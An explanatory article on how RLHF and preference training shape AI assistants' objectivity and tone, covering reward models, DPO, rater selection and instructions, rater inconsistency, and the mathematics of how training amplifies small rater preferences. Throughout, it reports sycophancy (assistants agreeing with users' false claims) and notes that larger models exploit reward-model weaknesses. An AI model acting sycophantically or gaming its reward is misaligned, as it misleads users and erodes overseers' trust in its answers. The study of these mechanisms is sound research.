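# How human feedback training shapes the objectivity and tone of AI assistants

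## How human ratings train an assistant's answers and tone

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to answer people's requests. Much of that fine-tuning uses human judgement. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes the assistant more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model to produce answers that score highly on a measure learned from people's ratings. Preference training is the broader term for all methods that fine-tune on judgements of which answer is better, with or without reinforcement learning.

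Developers turned to ratings because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum against the right total, but it has no similar reference for checking whether an explanation is clear. People can usually tell which of two answers they like better, even when they couldn't have written either. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a core reason why the method works so well. But someone may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is pleasant and takes their side. Training follows the preference in either case, so ratings can make an assistant more or less objective.

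### From text predictor to assistant

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. Its use in general-purpose assistants began with InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and most later methods are variations on it.

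Human feedback training starts with a base model, a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. When given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions in the same style, since web pages also contain lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This teaches the model to answer requests, but it is slow and expensive, and it doesn't teach the model which of two passable answers is better.

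OpenAI next collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rater (anyone who compares or scores answers, here a contractor) ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the rater ranked higher. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that predicts how raters would judge the answer.

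In the last step, optimisation, the assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this. Because the reward model replaces the raters in this step, it passes its mistakes on to the assistant until somebody collects fresh comparisons. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through the steps only once, and teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

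Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the supplied text contains everything the answer needs, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is evidence that ratings can make a model more truthful, but it comes from a favourable case, because raters can catch inventions by checking the source text. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias.

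### From votes to a score

To turn votes into numbers, reward models mostly rely on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any gap in score into a probability. A gap of zero means an even split, and a large positive gap means that nearly everyone picks A. The inverse function converts p, the share of votes for A, back into a gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds.

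Suppose a user's message contains a mistake, and raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. If 60% prefer the agreeing answer, the reward gap that fits those votes is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 in favour of agreeing. The gap would be 1.10 if 75% preferred it and 2.20 if 90% did.

Training adjusts the gap between the two answers' scores to reduce a loss. The loss for each pair is −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the reward model has scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. Each vote for the agreeing answer pushes the gap up, and each vote for the correction pushes it down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. If 60 of 100 votes favor the agreeing answer, then at a gap of 0.405 the 60 upward pushes of size 0.4 cancel the 40 downward pushes of size 0.6, and the gap stops changing.

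The score predicts raters' votes and doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so OpenAI had to shift its reward model's output to make the contractors' own written answers average zero. The answer raters choose may also be wrong. As Lambert points out, it is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may contain the same error.

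A 60/40 split also doesn't show how strongly raters preferred an answer. Among a hundred raters, all might have had only a slight preference, or sixty might have found the agreeing answer slightly nicer while forty noticed a serious error in it. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or a loss before training on it.

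Reward models predict raters' preferences only moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for raters in the held-out group. The gap was small, so the models had learned preferences that the raters largely shared.

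### From the score to the assistant's behaviour

If the last step simply maximised the score, the assistant would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore has two parts:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer the model writes to it during training. The first term is the expected reward, the average score over many prompts and answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over the new model's answers of the logarithm of how many times more probable each one has become since training began. An answer that has become twice as probable counts as ln 2, about 0.69, in that average, and one whose probability hasn't changed counts as 0.

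The number β sets how heavily the model is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase its reward. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers and away from its starting behaviour, so a small β means high pressure. (Some authors write the penalty's weight as 1/β, in which case a large β means high pressure.) InstructGPT's objective had a third part, which kept rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had made it worse at some reading and translation tests.

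Training penalises a model for moving away from its starting version because the reward model has seen only answers like that version's, and its scores are reliable only for such answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty keeps answers varied, where training might otherwise settle on one high-scoring reply. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chip company Nvidia, describes larger and more capable models as increasingly prone to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is the smaller of the two.

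The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ a constant for that prompt

Training reweights the answers the model could already produce. Two answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. Real training only approximates this solution, but the exponential explains why small preferences matter. When β is low, even a score gap of 0.405 can become a strong preference for one answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement.

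### What has changed since 2022

The first big simplification was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer then equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

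loss = −ln sigmoid(β × ln[new(chosen) / start(chosen)] − β × ln[new(rejected) / start(rejected)])

Developers can train the assistant on preference pairs directly, raising the probability of the winning answers relative to the losing ones. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method did at least as well as the older procedure, and it is much simpler to run. However, it doesn't change the votes themselves. With the 60/40 data, the ideal result is the same reward gap of 0.405, now stored in the assistant's own probabilities.

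In a second change, language models called AI graders now do part of the comparing, scoring another model's answers against written criteria. Lambert notes that their share of the work is unknown for the leading models. Some developers collect no new ratings of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model to score every answer in its RLHF stage, with a deduction for length. Any preferences that reward model learned in its own training can carry over to assistants whose developers collected no ratings themselves.

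Training for mathematics and programming can use checkable rewards, where a program compares the result with the known answer or runs tests, so no human ratings are needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, partly because a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors can be exploited during training. The guide concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two signals by ranking answers first by checkable correctness and then by learned preference, so a wrong answer can never outrank a correct one, however charming it is. This rule is attractive, but it only works where correctness can be checked.

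*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how these methods were combined. In 2024, open recipes that ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training with checkable rewards replaced the single pipeline of 2022. By 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had become central. In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models and merging them into one.

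Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how human preferences enter the training of its larger model, Super. The first stage sends each prompt either to a checking program or to a reward model. The developers then train specialist models, or "teachers", for skills such as reasoning and using software tools. One of them, the alignment teacher, is trained to be good at conversation, mainly through RLHF that uses some newly collected preference data. The final model then practises on prompts from each field while the matching teacher corrects its word choices. The alignment teacher handles 20% of the prompts in the first round of merging and 30% in the second, which aims partly to improve chat quality.

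Developers rely less on human ratings than they once did to train assistants in mathematics and code, where a program can confirm that a proof is correct. They still rely on ratings for conversation, because judging whether a reply about gun control is fair or too flattering still depends on someone's preference, or on a model's imitation of it.

### What a single vote records

A user writes that the 1994 US federal ban on assault weapons seems to have been a good law and asks whether that is right. One answer is friendly: "You have good instincts on this. The law barred the manufacture of certain semi-automatic rifles for civilian sale, and Congress should never have let it expire in 2004." Another sounds neutral: "Supporters hold that the ban made mass shootings less deadly. Opponents hold that it burdened lawful owners and did not cover the handguns used in most gun crime. Congress repealed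 it in 1998."

The neutral answer falsely states that Congress repealed the ban in 1998. The ban expired in 2004, as the friendly answer says. But the friendly answer gives only one side of the argument and compliments the user for agreeing with it.

| | Friendly answer | Neutral-sounding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: are the factual statements true? | Yes | No, the repeal never happened |
| Balance: do both sides get a fair hearing? | No, it argues for the ban | Yes |
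| Tone: how does it address the user? | Warm and flattering | Cool and plain |
| Perceived objectivity: how unbiased do people judge it to be? | Probably low, though less so among supporters of the ban | Probably high among readers who do not know the date |

When a rater picks the friendly answer, the label is the same whether the rater chose it for its correct date, its compliment, its agreement with the user or its shorter length. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

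More votes would help correct some of a reward model's errors. If the accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be long, a reward model can predict votes quite well by scoring length, and it will then overrate long answers that are wrong. Pairs that differ in only one respect would separate accuracy from length, but ordinary pairs differ in many respects at once. Raters' own preferences are a harder problem. Some raters like warmth and agreement for their own sake, so a reward model that gives points for agreement predicts their votes correctly, and more votes from the same people would only measure that preference more precisely.

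Asking raters finer questions also helps little if their answers are combined into one number. OpenAI had contractors record separately whether an InstructGPT answer made something up, expressed an opinion or passed a moral judgement, but trained the reward model on their rankings. The alignment teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* receives a score for each of several criteria, and training uses the mean, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another.

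The four properties in the table also call for different kinds of evidence. Accuracy needs a check against the record. Balance needs a comparison of how an answer treats each side, and a single answer may not be enough for that. A slant is a systematic lean towards one political side in what answers say, omit or emphasise, and it is easiest to see over many questions. A related test is even-handedness, which means that requests from opposing sides get the same quality of help, engagement and respect. To test it here, one could send the same question from a user who thinks the ban was a bad law and see whether the assistant praises that user's instincts too. An answer should balance opposing views on whether the ban was wise, but not on the year it ended, which is a matter of fact.

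Tone is the manner of an answer and is independent of its other qualities, so a warm answer can still correct the user. Perceived objectivity depends on the reader as much as on the text, and the only way to measure it is to ask people. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by asking raters to vote for the more objective answer. The votes would measure perceived objectivity, and the answer with the invented repeal would probably win.

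## The people who rate answers and the instructions they follow

A rater who compares the two answers about the assault weapons ban has some view of guns and instructions from the developer about what makes an answer good, and either can determine which answer the rater chooses. The best-documented early raters are the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, because OpenAI published how it chose them and part of their instructions. Later in 2022, the company trained ChatGPT by much the same method.

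### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It screened candidates on four criteria. The first two were how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers when flagging sensitive text (anything sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to upset people) and when ranking answers by quality. These criteria favoured people who already judged answers the way the researchers did. For the third, candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. For the fourth, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

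Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Among them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education but not politics, so readers cannot tell from them how the group leaned politically.

Any two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If every comparison split raters in the same proportion, about 84 in 100 would have preferred the more popular answer, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The 72.6% rate is respectable for a subjective task, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other 73% of the time in earlier work on summaries. A separate set of contractors, from the same suppliers but with no screening test, agreed with each other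 77.3% of the time, so screening probably didn't produce the agreement. Confusion about the task doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because all 19 survey respondents said the instructions were clear. Most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so little of this disagreement could show up in the training data.

While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it changed the instructions to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about.

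The evaluation instructions were specific about false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it is bad to answer that the matter is "not totally clear" and good to point out that she didn't go. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them. That question makes sense for a company selling an assistant, but it encourages raters to reward good service, including a pleasant manner.

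OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and this may have affected the model's tone in a way nobody intended. When someone asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would clearly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. They didn't test the explanation by training a second model without the instruction, but it fits the way reward models work. Such an answer may well sound objective, but it understates how much people know.

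### What OpenAI told its reviewers about politics

Political questions were a small part of InstructGPT's training. Of the prompts used to train its reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. Political bias became a public issue after ChatGPT's release, when users, many of them on the political right, complained about it. OpenAI replied in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) and conceded that many of the complaints were valid.

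OpenAI said its guidance to "reviewers", its word for raters, ranged from narrow rules, such as a ban on completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". In its guidelines, it explicitly told reviewers not to favour any political group, and it called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". Staff met the reviewers every week to answer questions. The company also released part of the guidelines, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers what the model should do when a user brings up a "culture war" topic.

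A rule against favouring a group forbids deliberate favouritism, but it helps less when a rater doesn't notice the favouritism because the answer matches the rater's own assumptions. The advice on controversial topics also doesn't specify which topics are controversial. Whether the assault weapons ban reduced deaths, for example, is a factual question that people dispute along party lines, and two careful reviewers could treat it differently under the same guideline. OpenAI seems to have recognised some of these problems, since it promised clearer instructions about bias. It also named the reviewers' demographics as a possible source of bias and said it was working on publishing aggregate demographic figures.

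### What xAI told its tutors

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has said he wants "a maximum truth-seeking AI". In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described how the company trained its "tutors", the people who rate answers from its chatbot Grok. The report drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

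Much of xAI's training document for its tutors would also suit OpenAI. Its ten principles include "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and tutors were not to let Grok impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. But xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and described wokeness as "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was to avoid the topics of racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism unless a user raised them.

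Tutors probably learned more from the worked examples than from the principles. One answer listed what the US government was doing about the "border crisis". xAI marked it as a violation because it left out the government's critics, which was a fair and ordinary demand for balance. Another answer agreed that people can be racist against white people, then added that racism is often systemic and that its consequences may differ for marginalised groups. xAI marked this as a violation too, because the addition asserted a subjective view without evidence or alternative perspectives. Attributing that view to the people who hold it would have been consistent with the first example, but xAI's remedy was to remove it and leave a "hard yes" without the "however".

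None of the examples Business Insider published penalises an answer for leaning right, though the outlet chose which ones to print. Four workers said the training appeared to heavily prioritise right-wing beliefs, and one of them called the project "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another worker, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, thought it was "very normal work".

xAI also told tutors to reject answers claiming that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". As a principle this is right, and it is the same idea as OpenAI's Hillary Clinton example. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides when one side has no merit. According to Business Insider, a separate xAI project on "political neutrality" taught Grok to be open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. An assistant that follows both instructions could be blunt about one disputed claim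 and open-minded about another, depending on its tutors' sense of which is which.

These accounts describe what the two companies asked raters to do. They don't measure how much the instructions changed either chatbot's behavior. That effect also depends on the base model, the choice of prompts and the rest of training.

### Whether different raters produce a different model

A fair test of how raters affect an assistant keeps the prompts and the training method fixed and changes only the raters. That requires data on who gave each rating, which many preference datasets don't include. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an early large attempt to collect such data. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held some 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, scored the answers, and filled in a survey about themselves. Some of the conversations were deliberately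 about values or controversial subjects. Researchers can use PRISM to link preferences to people, but a difference between two people's scores doesn't show that training on those scores would produce different assistants.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on human ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness (how well the answer recognises the user's feelings). To get varied answers, the researchers used a model without safety training and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality.

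Ali and colleagues estimated by regression that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. They then used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven small models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. An AI grader scored the results. The table shows the group differences, pooled over the seven models, next to the effects of two technical choices.

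| What changed in training | Difference in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | +0.049 emotional awareness |
| White instead of Black raters | +0.046 emotional awareness |
| Female instead of male raters | −0.035 toxicity |
| Five-point instead of yes/no ratings | −0.044 toxicity |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | −0.084 toxicity |

Changing the raters changed the models by 3 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on everybody's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so replacing men with women made about a seventh as much difference as fine-tuning itself. The method of combining ratings mattered more than the sex of the raters. This may be partly because keeping every rating leaves more training data than reducing them to one per answer. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all (0.229).

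Conservatives gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. This is probably because generous raters also give good marks to answers that the AI grader scores low, so the model learns to produce more of them. The grader's standard may also be closer to that of liberal raters. Ali and colleagues found that the grader agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which makes it usable but doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness it applies.

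The study didn't measure political slant, and only about a fifth of its participants placed themselves on the conservative side. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so a rater's group doesn't predict well how that person will rate a given answer.

### Whether a rater would give the same rating twice

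Each of Ali and colleagues' participants rated an answer only once, so the study can't separate settled preferences from passing moods. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings aren't preferences at all. It starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and made one up because they were asked.

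The researchers looked for the same inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, they compared each rater's scores for differently worded requests with the same meaning. The scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

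Forty-four of the inconsistent PRISM cases involved the same prompt and answer. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference and 14 to preferences that raters had made up on the spot. In one of the 14, a rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time. If so, perceived objectivity can vary within one reader as well as between readers.

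There are reasons to doubt the strongest version of this argument. PRISM's participants scored several models' opening answers side by side, so a bland greeting could score lower because a better one appeared beside it. And most preference training uses comparisons, where changes in a rater's strictness from day to day do no harm as long as the rater is equally strict with both answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one usually reflects a stable preference. The Kanye West case illustrates their concern, which is with judgements about values such as political neutrality.

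They also argue that the inconsistency skews results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This is a large effect, but the consistent raters may not be the better judges, because someone who marks nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. The paper leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

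Working conditions might also bias ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. If a whole workforce shifted in the same direction, collecting more votes would not cancel the shift. They propose an audit to look for this effect but do not demonstrate that it exists, and most of the public evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderators rather than from people comparing answers.

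### Whether guidelines and mixed panels can correct for raters' leanings

Developers can reasonably reply that raters, like jurors, don't need to be free of opinions. Developers can write clear guidelines on what to look for, train raters to apply them consistently, and use a panel with mixed views to balance out any remaining leanings.

The evidence for guidelines and training is mostly indirect. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the votes of contractors they hadn't been trained on almost as well as the votes of those they had, as one would expect if shared instructions had produced a shared standard. But all of these people belonged to the same small, screened team, and OpenAI had not divided them by politics, so the experiment doesn't show that instructions can get a committed liberal and a committed conservative to agree on an answer about guns. Ali and colleagues gave every participant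 written definitions of the five qualities, and people who rated the same answer still differed in 85% of cases, although even a one-point difference on the five-point scale counted.

A direct test of the instructions' effect would give two similar groups of raters different instructions for the same answers, train a model on each group's votes, and compare the models. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research of this kind. The over-hedging they noticed suggests that instructions can strongly affect a model's behavior, and that they can introduce a new fault while correcting an old one.

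Simple arithmetic supports politically mixed panels of raters. Suppose 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives prefer answer A to answer B. If liberals cast 80% of the votes, A wins 62% of them, and a reward model fitted to those votes scores A higher by ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the vote splits evenly and the gap is zero. Ali and colleagues' results partly support this, since keeping or averaging everyone's ratings worked better than letting the majority decide, though they measured toxicity rather than slant. A zero gap only means that the reward model has no preference between A and B, and both could be one-sided. Finding answers that both groups like requires a different way of combining the votes.

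Guidelines also shift influence from the raters to the people who write the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. One remedy is to publish the rules and let outsiders challenge them. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the *Model Spec*. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the rules, and changed some where they didn't. This is a better check on the rule-writers than asking them to be fair, though people can agree on a rule more easily than on whether a particular answer follows it.

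Balancing a panel of raters corrects only for biases that differ among its members. If liberals and conservatives both like being told they are right, an evenly mixed panel will reward answers that agree with the rater as reliably as a lopsided one.

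## Preference data that reward agreement with the user

If raters like being told they are right, they should tend to choose replies that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in hh-rlhf, a public dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies to each, as Bai, Jones and colleagues explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

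### What the votes reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the part of the dataset about helpfulness. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness, good writing and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the raters' choices from these labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

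Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie. Each α is the feature's weight, estimated from the votes, when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in score split into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of votes on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore seem to cover much of what a reward model can learn from these votes.

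With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most influential features, though an authoritative manner mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers. When a user was mistaken, agreeing with them could therefore offset part of the disadvantage of being wrong.

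The control for truthfulness depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. The researchers checked labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling, which is reassuring. But the analysis also pools users who were right with users who were wrong, even though an assistant should agree with users who are right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these cases by having an AI grader assess whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They graded hh-rlhf and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes between models' answers from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment has raters from five countries. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%.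 In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is for agreeing with people who are right, which weakens the explanation that raters just want flattery. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly on the invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't control for an answer's other qualities, so some of each gap may come from features that often accompany agreement, such as warmth.

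A reward model can learn to overrate agreement, much as it can learn to overrate long answers, even from votes for responses that were right to agree. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn to reward agreement and then keep rewarding it when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the votes to test it.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on cases where agreeing with the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a brief correction, a fuller correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the test hard, they used the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at the agreeing answer. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the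 fuller correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeing answers with the fuller corrections. They mostly chose the corrections, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Those who chose the agreeing answers probably found them convincing because they didn't know the facts. The answers weren't flattering them, since the workers hadn't written the messages.

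### How training amplifies a small preference

A six-point advantage sounds too small to matter. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training can turn it into a large change in behaviour.

Suppose a user writes that Congress repealed the assault weapons ban in 1998. Half of the starting model's answers agree, and the other half correct the user by saying that the ban expired in 2004. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the reward model scores it 0.405 higher.

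The derivation begins with the exact solution to the training objective. Let k stand for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, e^(k × r), where r is the answer's score, and divides the result by Z, the average weight over all the starting model's answers. Now let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The agreement rate is the average of A, and it follows from the solution that

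change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(k × r)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight, on average, than correcting ones. Because A is only ever 0 or 1, the same result has a more concrete form:

change in agreement rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here p is the starting agreement rate, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. In the example, every correcting answer scores 0 and every agreeing answer scores 0.405. At a pressure of 1, m₀ is 1, m₁ is 1.5 and Z is 1.25. Agreement rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.10, from 50% to 60%. At a pressure of 5, m₁ is about 7.6 and agreement rises to about 88%.

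At a pressure of 1, the model agrees with the false claim as often as raters chose the agreeing answer. At higher pressure, it agrees much more often. Even if only 56% of raters chose the agreeing answer, a pressure of 5 would raise the model's agreement from 50% to 77%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model is undecided (p = 0.5). If only 1% of the starting model's answers agree with the false claim, training with the same preference and a pressure of 5 raises that share to about 7%, so a model that starts out firmly correct mostly stays correct.

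### From raters' bias to the reward gap

When pressure is low, the weight e^(k × r) is close to 1 + k × r, so the condition becomes simpler. Agreement rises if the agreeing answers have a higher average score than the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

They trace this gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Votes between two agreeing answers can't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. To measure the raters' bias, they take the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, convert it to log-odds as before, and average over all the mixed pairs. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough votes, this average equals the mean reward gap. If the fit is imperfect, the bias guarantees a gap in the same direction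 only when it exceeds a margin of error.

The bias toward agreement favours whatever the user believes, so it has no fixed political direction. A dataset with equal numbers of users for and against gun control would still train the reward model to score agreement highly.

Counting wins isn't enough to find the bias, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided results. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers each get 60% of the vote against the correction, while the other 10% are so bad that they each get only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are −0.095. Very light training would slightly reduce agreement. At a pressure of 1, however, agreement would rise from 50% to 57%, the opposite of what a developer would predict from the average log-odds alone, because the terrible answers would almost disappear and the mildly popular ones would become more common.

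These percentages assume unlimited votes and perfect optimisation, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast the behaviour of any particular assistant.

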